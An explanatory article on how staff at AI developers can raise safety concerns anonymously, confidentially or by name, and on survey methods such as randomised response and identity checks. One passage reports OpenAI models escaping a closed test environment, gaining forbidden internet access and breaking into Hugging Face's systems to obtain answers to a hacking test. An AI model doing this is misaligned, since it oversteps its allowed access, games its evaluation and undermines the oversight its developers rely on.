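# Anonymous and attributed expression of safety concerns by staff at AI developers

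## What it means to speak anonymously, confidentially or by name

Employees of AI developers, the companies that build large AI models, sometimes believe that their employer's work is unsafe. They may tell a manager, answer an internal survey, use a reporting channel, sign an open letter or talk to a journalist. Whether they do this under their own names affects how much they disclose, what can happen to them afterwards and how far others can rely on what they say.

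Two cases from 2026 show the difference. In July, Julie Steele, a member of technical staff at OpenAI, signed "Pacing the Frontier" under her own name. In this public letter, AI staff asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. The entry directly below hers reads "Anonymous — OpenAI" in a copy of the signatory list kept by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). In September, two people who had attended an OpenAI staff meeting told New York Times reporters that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The Irish Times, which also carried the story, did not name them.

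Anyone can ask Steele what she meant, and OpenAI's management can see that she signed. Only the reporters can ask the people from the meeting follow-up questions, and a manager who wanted to know who had talked would have to work it out from who attended. Steele's signature records an opinion she shares with the other signers, whereas the people from the meeting described an event that anyone else there could confirm or deny.

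### Four formats

An anonymous statement is one that nobody, including whoever collects it, can link to the speaker. For a verified anonymous statement, a checker confirms the speaker's employment, then deletes the link to the speaker's name or never stores one. The collector of a confidential statement knows who spoke and promises not to tell others. An attributed statement carries the speaker's name, either inside the company or in public. The audience is worth stating, because an engineer who signs a memo to her head of safety gives her name to her employer, but the public sees neither her name nor the memo.

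| Format | Who knows the name | Who could find it out | Can anyone ask the speaker more? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous | Nobody | Anyone who recognises the details, the writing style or a technical trace | Only if the speaker chooses to come back |
| Verified anonymous | Nobody, once the checker has dropped any link | Anyone who recognises the details, and a checker who secretly kept the link | Only if the speaker chooses to come back |
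| Confidential | The collector | Anyone who recognises the details or gets into the collector's records | Yes, the collector can |
| Attributed inside the company | The people who receive the statement | Anyone they pass it to | Yes, the employer can |
| Attributed in public | Everyone | Nobody needs to | Yes, anyone can |

Verified anonymity means checking who people are without keeping a link between their names and what they say. A medical survey shows two ways to do this. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, mailed questionnaires about combat, sexual assault and other traumas to 324 US veterans. One group got a confidential version, with a visible tracking code on the front page. For another group, the code was only on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival before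 shuffling the questionnaire in with the others. A further group used unmarked envelopes and sent back a coded postcard separately, so the researchers knew who had replied but could never match a reply to a name.

A company could use either the envelope or the postcard method with its staff. The envelope method requires more trust, because a link between name and answers exists until somebody opens the post, and the respondent has to believe that this person will destroy it. The postcard method doesn't require this trust, but it gives the organiser less control. As Murdoch and colleagues point out, a person can send in two questionnaires, or a postcard and no questionnaire, without anyone knowing.

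The signer listed as "Anonymous" below Steele's name may have signed either anonymously or confidentially. If the organisers checked the person's job and kept a record of the name, the signature was confidential.

### When "anonymous" means confidential

Universities, which have to describe their studies correctly to ethics boards, use "anonymous" strictly, and a study does not qualify merely because it doesn't ask for names. Claremont McKenna College's *Anonymous vs. Confidential* rules out any design with a code that ties a person to a pseudonym or number. Under the stricter standard in Clark University's *Anonymous vs Confidential*, data stop being anonymous once there is a reasonable probability that someone could guess who the subject is. The University of Maine's *Anonymous vs. Confidential* lists details that in combination can identify a person in a small sample, such as age, race,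 occupation and years in that occupation.

Two consultants at the survey firm Mercer Sirota told SHRM, the US association for human resources professionals, in 2018 that most employee surveys are confidential but not anonymous, because the company typically receives details such as each respondent's business unit and length of service. Microsoft, which sells a staff survey product called Viva Glint, acknowledges that people sometimes use the two words interchangeably. It says its own surveys are not anonymous because, without identities, customers could not accurately break results down by group or follow trends from one survey to the next. Some employers go further and keep each respondent's identity so that analysts can link the person's answers to other information about them over time, a practice discussed in *Identified Employee Surveys* (Saari and Scherbaum, 2011).

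What a promise of confidentiality covers depends on the survey's settings. According to Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy*, a confidential survey needs at least three responses before any result appears. The sample notice to employees gives a minimum group size of five, and comments appear word for word once ten people have answered the question. An administrator at the employer may still be able to see who answered what, for instance to meet a legal obligation, unless the organisation has switched off that access. Minimum group sizes stop a manager from reading one person's score off a chart, but they don't stop an administrator with the raw file from seeing individual answers, or keep a comment from identifying its writer by mentioning a project only one person works on.

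The press also confuses anonymity with confidentiality. Federal Times' *What do you think of your boss* (2024) answers "yes" to the question of whether the US government's yearly staff survey is anonymous. Its reasons are that public data do not identify respondents and that the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the survey, gives agencies no raw data. These are good protections, but they only limit disclosure. They don't show whether the Office itself can link answers to people, which determines whether the survey is anonymous.

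Employees may take a personal reminder to complete a survey as a sign that it isn't confidential, but this is not a very reliable test. In 2019, SHRM described a worker who received an email noting that she had not completed her survey, which led a Forbes columnist to doubt that anything in it was confidential. The suspicion is reasonable, but the postcard method lets an organiser know who has replied without knowing what they wrote. An employee who gets a reminder cannot tell whether the organiser can also see her answers.

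A survey that stores no names is still open to re-identification, which means working out who an unnamed speaker is from details, small groups or technical traces. SHRM's article lists department, title, salary level and years of service as details that together can be enough. The consultants and human resources executives it quotes are offering their judgement and give no figures for how often employers do this. Their judgement is plausible for small organisations, where few people share the same combination of details. Murdoch and colleagues printed a code on their questionnaires for age band, years and branch of service, and benefit status. That code could fit hundreds of thousands of veterans, whereas a team name and a start date at an AI developer may fit one person.

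In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked its own staff for their name, team and start date in its *Claude at Work Survey*. The study it published from the survey quotes employees without naming them, so "confidential" is the closest description of their responses. The study acknowledges that people may have exaggerated how much Claude helped them, because the answers were not anonymous and came from Anthropic's own employees, and says future research would benefit from anonymous collection. That survey was about productivity, and flattering answers would be a greater concern in one about whether the company is behaving safely.

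### Surveys and reports

People who collect staff concerns often want both to estimate how common a view is and to learn about specific problems, and these aims call for different methods. A staff survey asks many employees the same questions to make that estimate, while a report is one person's account of a specific problem, which somebody can then investigate.

Murdoch and colleagues write that a survey estimate is accurate only if respondents are representative of the population, answer the questions, and answer honestly. Individual answers do not need to be checkable, but non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who do not, distorts the estimate. Anthropic's survey drew 68 responses from posts in internal chat channels and another 64 from direct messages to 207 people, a response rate of 31%. The researchers thought that employees with strong opinions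 about Claude, in either direction, were probably more likely to take part. The 132 responses show what kinds of experience staff have, but they are a weak basis for estimating what share of the company has them.

Anonymity makes it harder to tell whether the people who answered a survey differ from those who did not. An organiser who does not know who answered usually cannot follow up with the people who did not, or compare the two groups. A confidential survey allows both.

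A report does not need to be representative, because one employee in a thousand may be the only one who knows that a safety test did not happen. Her account does need details that someone can check, such as a date, a system, a document or the name of the person who made the decision. It also helps a great deal if an investigator can ask her follow-up questions, because people tend to leave out what they take for granted when they first give an account.

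The number of sources in a news story can be mistaken for a measure of how common a view is. The New York Times story drew on a dozen employees across several companies, and six of them said that some AI workers were urging executives to pause development. Their agreement makes that claim more credible, but it doesn't show how many AI workers want a pause, because the reporters did not choose their sources at random. Signature counts have a similar weakness, since a letter doesn't record the people who read it and disagreed.

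### What only staff can see

Staff testimony matters more because outsiders mostly cannot inspect AI developers for themselves. This is the basis of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of whom withheld their names. In a passage The Hill quoted, the signers argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold these companies accountable. They said broad confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Among other things, they asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

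On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a closed test environment that month and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Far more staff spoke up afterwards. Eight days later, Nolan (2026) described the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by September researchers at several companies were giving warnings under their own names.

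The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so outside testers had no chance to find the problem. Some employees had seen parts of the problem. According to OpenAI's later technical account, around 26 May, eight weeks before the disclosure, an internal team observed an AI agent (a model working through a task on its own) using an improvised message board and gaining internet access against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

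Suppose that a member of the May team had taken the matter to a regulator in June. A useful report would have named the software server that the agents were writing to and the training run, and anyone with access to the logs could have checked it within a day or so. Those details would also have narrowed the possible sources to a handful of people. A vaguer report ("models are getting around their restrictions") would have protected the speaker better but given an investigator almost nothing to check. A staff survey that month might usefully have shown how many employees doubted the company's containment, but it would not have led anyone to the server. Inside knowledge also had limits, since the employees who looked into the June alert had much of the evidence and judged the alert less serious than it was.

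### Candour, retaliation risk and validity

Three measures are useful for comparing the formats. One is candour, or how closely what people say matches what they believe. Fear of the employer can lower it, but so can other pressures. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that AI researchers had long avoided speaking too publicly because they were scared of seeming alarmist or extreme. Colleagues can create that fear without any help from management. Some people still speak candidly under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote publicly in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. He seems to have held little back, but his example doesn't show how many colleagues kept quiet.

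Retaliation is harm done to a speaker for speaking, such as dismissal, loss of equity, exclusion from work or blacklisting. Losing equity may be an especially strong concern at present, because as of September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning to go public within a year. The risk of retaliation depends on who could find out the speaker's name as well as who already has it, so a confidential survey with a careless administrator can be more dangerous than it sounds.

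A result is valid if it measures what its publisher claims it measures. Honest answers alone do not guarantee validity. Murdoch and colleagues note that an anonymous survey might attract a disproportionate number of people who have had the experience in question, which would make the estimate too high even if everyone told the truth. Similarly, a report can be wrong because an honest witness misunderstood what she saw.

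Asking for team and seniority in a safety survey lets an analyst see whether the people who run containment tests are more worried than the sales staff, which matters a good deal in interpreting the results. But each such question also makes the respondent easier to identify. Deborah Roland, a human resources executive quoted by SHRM in 2019, advised employers who want candid answers to collect fewer of these details.

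## Whether people answer more honestly when they are not named

Roland's advice assumes that people tell the truth more readily when they are harder to identify. Survey researchers have tested this for decades, usually by asking about things people would rather hide, such as cheating, drug use or an unpopular vote. People generally admit to more when they feel less exposed, but the size of the effect varies greatly, and some of the extra admissions are false.

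### Admissions under anonymity and under confidentiality

Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates, some of whom answered anonymously and others under a promise of confidentiality. The researchers had independent information about whether 79 of the students had cheated. Among those who had, 74% admitted it under anonymity but only 25% under confidentiality. Both percentages come from small groups, but even with only twenty people in each, chance would rarely produce a gap of 49 points.

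This is a problem for employers because most staff surveys are confidential. If a company uses one to find out how many employees have signed off on a safety evaluation they had doubts about, the figure could be far too low, even if the company keeps every answer confidential.

Reassuring wording raises admissions less reliably than anonymity does. Ong and Weiss also told some students that a behaviour was common and others that it was rare, but this made no difference to what they admitted. *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Yan, 2016) lists thirteen comparisons of questions with and without a "forgiving" introduction, such as one saying that almost everyone has probably committed vandalism at some time. Admissions rose by as much as 71% in some comparisons but fell in five.

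Removing the interviewer works more reliably. In all seven comparisons that Yan lists, people reported more when they filled in the answers themselves, and in one, reported cocaine use was 1.81 times as high on a computer as face to face. But many people still conceal the truth. Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann (2012), in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, cite a study by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau that checked university alumni's answers against their grade records. Among those with a poor grade average, 83% falsely denied it by telephone and 62% did so online.

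In their review *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007), Tourangeau and Yan concluded that people edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or repercussions from third parties. Full anonymity should remove the repercussions, but people may still feel embarrassed when nobody is watching. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson found that people substantially under-reported LGBT identity and anti-gay sentiment even under anonymous and very private conditions. An AI researcher who thinks of herself as careful may similarly find it hard to admit, even on an anonymous form, that she let a bad test result pass.

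### The accountability objection

Anonymity also removes a reason to answer carefully, because nobody can ask respondents to explain their answers or think less of them for answering at random. Lelkes and colleagues (2012) found that complete anonymity increased the number of sensitive admissions but made answers less accurate. Guidance for expert panels in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* describes a similar trade-off, in which anonymous members express their views more freely but nobody can hold them accountable for their votes.

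Fear and carelessness probably distort answers to different questions. Fear matters most when a possible answer could get the respondent into trouble, as with questions about whether she has seen a safety finding left out of a report or whether she trusts the chief executive. It affects only the people who would have to give that answer, which is why Yan separates questions that are sensitive for everybody, like income, from questions that are sensitive only for some. Carelessness does the most harm when a good answer takes effort, such as recalling how many times in the past six months a deadline shortened a safety test, or estimating the probability of a serious incident within a year. Open comments and ratings of a particular manager give a respondent with a grudge the most opportunity to do harm without consequences for herself.

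Hiding names did not make discussions less polite in a trial at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, where three or four reviewers typically discuss each submitted paper in writing. In *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions with names visible or hidden. A language model gave posts an average politeness score of 3.73 out of 5 when names were hidden and 3.71 when they were visible. Junior reviewers wrote about as much either way. Senior reviewers had less influence when names were hidden, with the final decision closest to a senior reviewer's initial score for 40% of papers, compared with 50% when names were visible.

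However, the meta-reviewers, who decided which papers to accept, could see the names of reviewers in the hidden group. By the definitions used here, the arrangement was therefore confidential rather than fully anonymous, and a reviewer who wrote something abusive would still have been accountable for it. The trial provides little evidence about behaviour under full anonymity, but it suggests that hiding names from colleagues can weaken deference to senior staff without making people rude.

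### Why more admissions can mean less accuracy

Researchers often lack an independent record of the truth, so they compare methods by how many people admit to something and treat the highest figure as the best. They call this the "more is better" assumption. It is reasonable if the only error is concealment, but wrong if a method also produces false positives, where people say yes when the true answer is no.

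An anonymous survey can measure a rare event less accurately than a named one, even if more witnesses answer honestly, because false answers from a small share of the many people who saw nothing can outnumber the true reports. Suppose that 50 employees in a company of 1,000 have seen someone skip a required safety test. In a named survey, 25 of them say so and nobody else does, which gives 2.5%. In an anonymous survey, 40 of them say so, but 6% of the other 950 also tick "yes" because they misread the question or want to annoy management. Those 57 false answers bring the total to 9.7%, which is further from the true figure of 5% than the named survey's result.

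Reported numbers can also rise for reasons unrelated to honesty. In another of Yan's examples, people reported an average of 2.62 sexual partners over five years when the response options stopped at "5 and more", and 5.33 when they ran up to "100 and more". Without a record of the true numbers, nobody can tell from these averages which list produced more accurate answers.

It isn't clear which opinions about AI safety people would want to hide. On a product team, the embarrassing opinion may be that the company is moving recklessly, while on a safety team it may be that the danger seems exaggerated. Anonymity could then raise reported concern in one group and lower it in the other, with both groups answering more honestly. An organiser who assumes that more honest answers always show more concern will misjudge the safety team.

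### Randomised response

Randomised response protects people by adding chance to their answers, so that even someone holding the completed form cannot be sure what it means. The statistician Stanley Warner introduced it in 1965. In his version each person answers either a question or its opposite:

1. The organiser writes two opposite statements, for example "I have seen a safety finding left out of a report" and "I have never seen a safety finding left out of a report".
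2. Each employee privately spins a spinner that points to the first statement with a known probability p, and to the second the rest of the time.
3. She says truthfully whether the chosen statement is true of her, "yes" or "no", and tells nobody which statement it was.
4. The organiser counts the "yes" answers and works back to the share of people who have seen such an omission.

The last step works because "yes" answers come from two places. People who have seen an omission say "yes" when they draw the first statement, and people who have not say "yes" when they draw the second:

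yes rate = p × share + (1 − p) × (1 − share)

Solving for the share gives Warner's estimator:

share = (observed yes rate + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p = 0.75 and 40 of 100 employees say "yes", the estimated share who have seen an omission is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / (1.5 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.5, or 30%. As a check, if 30 employees have seen an omission, then on average three-quarters of them (22.5) and a quarter of the other 70 (17.5) say "yes", which makes 40.

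The protection makes the estimate less precise. If 100 people were asked directly and 30% said yes, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. With the spinner, the yes rate has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 points, and dividing by 0.5 doubles that to about 10. The organiser would need roughly 460 people with the spinner to match the precision of asking 100 directly.

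Estimates are much less precise for small groups. With 16 people, as in one Anthropic staff survey, the standard error is about 24 percentage points, so an estimate of 30% would be compatible with anything from nobody to more than three-quarters of the group. The error is only slightly smaller if the 16 are the entire team. A direct question answered honestly by everyone would then have no sampling error, but the spinner alone would still produce a standard error of about 22 points.

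The organiser can recover precision by raising p, but this gives employees less protection. In the example above, a manager who obtains one "yes" form and knows the overall result can put the chance that the employee who filled it in saw an omission at 56%, compared with 30% for an employee picked at random. With p = 0.9, the standard error for 100 people falls to about 6 points, but the chance that a "yes" came from someone who saw an omission rises to 79%. At p = 0.5, the answers would give no information about either the individual or the company.

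All of this assumes that people follow the spinner's instructions. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) concluded from a national telephone survey and eight internet surveys of American adults that respondents were either unable or unwilling to use the technique properly. Random answering pulls Warner's estimate towards 50%. If a fifth of employees answer "yes" or "no" at random, a true share of 5% comes out as 14%, and anyone who assumes that higher estimates are more accurate would mistake this error for greater honesty.

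### List experiments and a test against real votes

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a total. The organiser randomly splits people into two groups and asks each person how many items on a list apply to them, without asking which ones. One group's list has an additional, sensitive item. If that group's average is higher by 0.2, the sensitive item applies to about 20% of people. If all or none of the items on the longer list apply to someone, their total reveals their answer to the sensitive item.

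Yan reports that studies using such lists found more employee theft and unethical behaviour at work than direct questions did. But Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro say in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016) that the work on unethical behaviour, like many other such comparisons, had no true figure to check the results against.

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared survey answers with official election results. In 2011 Mississippi voters rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception, although polls had suggested it would pass. The researchers surveyed people by phone in 19 counties that had opposed it more strongly than their politics would predict, using public records to select only people who had voted. In those counties, 65.3% of votes were "no". When asked directly, about 30% of respondents said they had voted "no", and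 almost 20% gave no answer.

Their randomised response question used a coin instead of a pair of opposite statements. Respondents tossed it in private and were to answer "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted "yes". Only "no" voters who tossed tails, about half of them, should have answered "no". Among those who answered, 31.5% said "no", and doubling that gives an estimated "no" vote of 63%.

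In the list experiment, one group heard four items, including paying union dues and giving money to a Tea Party candidate, and another group heard the same four plus voting "yes" on the amendment. The groups averaged 1.54 and 2.11 items. Allowing for rounding, the difference implies that 56% voted "yes" and 44% voted "no", well below the actual "no" share. Even with 1,352 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the "no" share ran from 31% to 57%. With 100 people, a list experiment that noisy would have a standard error of about 25 points.

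| Method | What the respondent does | Average error in the "no" vote across counties | Gave no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | Says how they voted | 25 points too low | 19% |
| List experiment | Says how many items apply | 18 points too low | 2–3% |
| Endorsement experiment | Rates a politician, with or without a reminder that he backed the amendment | 3 points too high | Under 1% |
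| Randomised response | Answers according to a private coin toss | 1.5 points too high | 13% |

These errors are calculated before adjusting for who responded. After adjustment, the error for randomised response grows to as much as 4.5 points and the error for the endorsement experiment to 8, while the estimate from the direct question is still more than 23 points too low.

Randomised response did very well here, but some people seem to have skipped the coin toss. About 65% of those willing to report their first toss said it was heads, when about 50% should have. Adjusting for people who simply said "heads" without tossing lowered the estimated "no" vote to 54.9%. About 8% also answered "no" to a practice question about whether they had voted at all, when everyone should have said "yes". Stray "no" answers like these to the main question would have moved the estimate closer to the truth even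 if people were no more honest. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked for this and found that counties with more stray answers in the practice round did not have higher estimates of the "no" vote.

### A test on individuals

A survey can get the total right only because false admissions cancel out concealment. To rule that out, a researcher has to know the truth about each person. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, came close to this with an online survey of 6,505 people who first played one of two dice games for a $2 bonus. Some had to predict a roll privately, so they could cheat without any risk. The researchers could estimate how many had cheated because only one in six predictions should be right. Others had to roll a six, and the computer recorded the roll.

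About a quarter of the players in the prediction game cheated. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, and a version of the forced "yes" or "no" method that had worked in Mississippi did no better. The crosswise model uses the same algebra as Warner's method but replaces the spinner with an innocent question, such as whether your mother's birthday is in January or February. People say only whether their answers to the two questions are the same or different. Overall, this method classified people no better than the direct question. Almost 30% of cheaters admitted cheating this way, but so did 10.7% of the honest players, who outnumbered the cheaters three to one. In the game with recorded rolls, where about 5% had cheated, the direct question gave the correct rate and the crosswise model overestimated it by about 8 percentage points.

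If a fifth of players picked an answer at random instead of working it out, that could produce false positives at about this rate. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) notes that researchers consider the crosswise model more prone to random answering than other randomised designs.

The dice games also give reason not to rely on Ong and Weiss's 74%. Höglinger and Jann promised anonymity too, and nine in ten cheaters in the prediction game still denied cheating. They acknowledge that some may have misunderstood the rules, and people recruited online for small payments differ from students in many ways. Still, the two results are so far apart that neither can be used to correct the results of another survey.

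### Letting the survey system add the noise

In the experiment most like a staff safety survey, *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers at two Bangladeshi garment factories by phone about threats and harassment by their direct supervisors. They argue that randomised response is poorly suited to repeated use inside an organisation, because a worker who fears retaliation can ignore the dice and say "no". Once enough people do that, a "yes" is no longer ambiguous, and the method stops protecting anyone.

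Their alternative, which they call hard garbling, has the survey system add the randomness instead of the worker. Workers answer the question, and the system records a random subset of responses as "yes", meaning a complaint, whatever the workers said. A worker whose recorded answer is "yes" can always say that the system did it. The organiser knows how often this happens and can correct for it. If the system turns 20% of responses into "yes" and the final yes rate is 30%, the share who really said "yes" is (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 12.5%.

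When asked directly, 9.9% of workers reported threatening behaviour, 1.5% physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Hard garbling raised those rates by 45%, 290% and 271%. The researchers had no independent record of the harassment, so here too the higher rates may not be more accurate. But workers did not have to read dice or compare birthdays, which removes one obvious source of false positives.

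The study also tested something close to Roland's advice. Some workers did not have to name their supervisor or production team, and this had no significant effect on what they reported. But the callers had reached the workers on their own phones, so leaving out the team may not have made anyone feel much safer. Without team labels, the researchers also could not have found that most victims were the only person on their team to report harassment.

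### From students and voters to AI staff

None of these experiments surveyed staff at an AI developer. The direction of the main effect very probably carries over, because these employees have the motives that Tourangeau and Yan describe and more money at stake than a student or a voter. According to Yan's slides, better-educated people and people with more to lose also edit their answers more. I would not apply any of the percentages to AI developers' staff.

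Anonymity is harder to preserve among people who know one another. In *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, a study of interview methods, one survey participant held back details because he or she knew several people at the university running the study and expected them to work out who had written the answers. A few thousand AI specialists who have shared offices and co-written papers are in much the same position, so removing their names should protect them better on tick-box questions than on open ones.

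AI staff might well follow a randomised procedure properly. In Mississippi, respondents aged 25 to 34 reported heads exactly half the time, and college-educated people came closer to the expected rate than others did. But AI staff are also unusually able to notice a tracking code in a survey link, or to calculate what a "yes" would reveal about them. If the organiser can still link names to answers, some of them will probably find out.

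Respondents also know whether they have cheated or voted, whereas many safety concerns are judgements about systems that nobody fully understands, so even an honest answer may be mistaken.

Indirect methods also need large samples. If 1,500 staff answered Warner's question with p = 0.75 and 40% said "yes", the standard error would be about 2.5 points, which is precise enough for a company-wide figure. For a 40-person team that tests containment, it would be about 15 points, so the method is least useful for small teams like this one, whose answers matter most. To estimate how much its staff hold back, a developer could ask everyone the same direct questions, with a random half answering anonymously and the other half confidentially.

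## Confirming that unnamed speakers are real staff while protecting their identity

The anonymous half of such a survey would need a check that respondents work for the company. Without one, a rival or a campaigner could fill in the form, and an AI model could fill it in many times. But any evidence an organiser collects for this check, such as a work email address or a photograph of a badge, can leak.

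Strict identity checks can collect a lot of personal data. In 18 of the EU's 27 member states, people who sign a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition, must give a national identifier or passport number along with their full name, address, date of birth and nationality, according to *Resilient civic participation* by IPTF, a group within the Ethereum blockchain project. This makes signatures hard to fake, but few AI employees would want to be on such a list if the petition criticised their employer.

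### Deleting names after the check

In "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter from February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse the US military permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers had no ties to any AI company or political group, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They let people sign without a public name, but only after a check:

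1. The signer proves that she works at Google or OpenAI, using her work email address or a document.
2. One organiser looks at the proof and sees her name.
3. The organiser deletes the identifying information within 24 hours.
4. The public list shows only "anonymous, verified current employee".

The signature is confidential for up to a day and becomes verified anonymous after the deletion. Only one organiser has access, so only that person could leak the names. But nobody checks the organiser's work, so signers have to trust that the deletion happens.

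The organiser can delete their own records, but a confirmation message sent to a work address also leaves a record in the employer's mail system, where an administrator could search for it. A signer can avoid this by sending a photograph of her badge from her own phone, but this gives the organiser a more revealing document.

The organisers disclosed three mistakes. A software bug let through one false signature, and they counted two people twice. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts the eventual number of signers at nearly a thousand, so these errors hardly affect the total. But there may have been more mistakes, because deleting the names also destroys the evidence that would reveal other duplicates.

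Suppose an engineer signs on Monday with her work email, isn't sure her signature went through, and signs again on Thursday with a badge photo. The organiser can't spot the duplicate because Monday's name is already gone. The list then has two identical lines that could belong to two people. Someone can also be listed twice if they sign anonymously and later sign by name, since the organiser can't tell which anonymous line to remove.

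Storing each email address as a hash, a scrambled version that comes out the same every time, gives speakers little protection. Anyone with the staff directory can hash every address in it and look for matches, which takes a computer less than a second for a few thousand employees. Mixing a secret key into the calculation stops outsiders, but anyone who obtains the key can still find the matches.

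Duplicate responses matter more in a small survey. If eight members of a team answer and four report a concern, a duplicate from one of those four raises the result from 50% to 56%.

### Checking without asking for names

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that works on protections for AI employees, doesn't ask for proof of employment in its 2026 survey. All questions are optional, including which company the respondent works for. The survey is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels staff can use.

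AIWI checks indirectly whether survey respondents are staff. It controls the entry points to the survey, so how someone arrives gives a first indication. It asks "trivial" questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and it watches for odd behaviour as people fill in the form. After collecting the data, it removes contradictory answers that suggest bad faith.

These checks would probably stop casual imposters, but a determined one could get past them. People can forward a survey link. A former employee could pass the insider questions, and a new hire might fail them. A correct answer might also reveal where the respondent works, even if she skipped that question. Because everything is optional, the most cautious respondents leave AIWI the least to check. Removing contradictory answers is reasonable, but it lets the organiser decide which responses count after seeing them. AIWI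 could make this easier to trust by publishing its rules in advance and reporting how many responses it removed.

Two of AIWI's statements about privacy also conflict. It promises "No IP tracking, no cookies, no metadata collection", but says that it monitors metadata on survey completion to find fake respondents. Metadata here means information about a response other than the answers, such as when someone started and how long they spent on each page. AIWI probably means that it records nothing about a respondent's device or network but looks at how they move through the form.

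The risk of identification depends on how precise the timing data is. A total duration in whole minutes would identify almost nobody, but exact start and finish times could identify someone if an employer's network log recorded that one employee connected to the survey site at 2:14 and left at 2:21. AIWI reduces this risk by telling people to use a personal device and a private network. It could remove the contradiction by listing exactly what it records and when it deletes that data. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

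Researchers disagree about how often AI chatbots answer online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by Prolific, a company that supplies research participants, that found little sign of it. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had published an earlier study of the problem, objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders test its authenticity checker. Even if Prolific is right, its result may not apply to a staff survey with an open link, because its participants had a record of reliable answers and people who arrive through such a link don't.

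### When nobody knows who answered

In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm, published a survey of "AI workers". Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82% had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Fear of blacklisting was cited by 42% and fear of losing equity by 40%.

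The article's headline and summary give no sample size and don't explain how Movchan found these people. "AI worker" could mean someone who trains models at OpenAI or someone who sets up a shop's chatbot. The headline is about safety, but the question also covered capability and accuracy concerns, so an employee who said nothing about a colleague's inflated accuracy figure would count towards the 82%.

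The survey can't support even a rough estimate of how often staff at AI developers keep quiet. If half of the respondents didn't work in AI, the true rate among those who did could be anywhere from 64% to 100%. If four-fifths didn't, it could be as low as 10%. Even if every respondent worked in AI, non-response bias could distort the figure.

Movchan's dealings with journalists are also a reason not to take its word for who answered. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, found that the firm had been pitching stories to journalists through invented publicists. The headshot of one, "June Barton", still carried the watermark of a website that generates fake faces. Clients told Harrison Dupré that they hadn't known. This doesn't show that Movchan invented survey respondents, but a reader should want to see its method before quoting its numbers.

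Blind, an anonymous app for professionals, gave more detail about its survey on layoffs. According to Mint's *More than half of India's AI workers expect layoffs soon*, Blind surveyed 1,552 people in India in July 2026 and left companies with fewer than 10 responses out of its company-level results. These details show what the percentages describe, but they don't make the sample representative.

### What a total can reveal

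Suppose a team of six completes a survey and all six report a safety concern. The published result, "6 of 6", contains no names, but the team's manager knows what every member said. A minimum group size of five, like the one in Microsoft's sample notice, would not prevent this. If only five report a concern, the sixth knows how all her colleagues answered.

Raising the minimum makes unanimous results less likely. If each person independently has a 70% chance of reporting a concern, all six members of a team will do so about 12% of the time, compared with about 3% for a team of ten. The organiser could also withhold unanimous results, but a manager who knows the rule and knows that everyone replied can infer from a blank that the team was unanimous. Merging small teams before the survey opens is safer.

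Publishing more than one total can also expose individuals in a large group. Suppose a company's dashboard shows 41 employees reporting a concern on Friday. One person joins and answers the survey over the weekend, and on Monday the dashboard shows 42. If nobody else has answered or changed an answer, the new employee reported a concern. Similarly, if a company publishes one total for a division of 60 people and another for its 59 engineers, anyone can subtract one from the other to work out what the one person who isn't an engineer said.

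The simplest remedy is to publish the figures once, after the survey closes, and only for groups that don't overlap. Rounding to the nearest ten helps a little, since 41 and 42 both become 40, but a change from 44 to 45 would still appear as a jump from 40 to 50.

Differential privacy is a more rigorous remedy, in which the organiser adds random noise to each published figure. It guarantees that changing one person's answer alters the probability of any published result by a limited factor:

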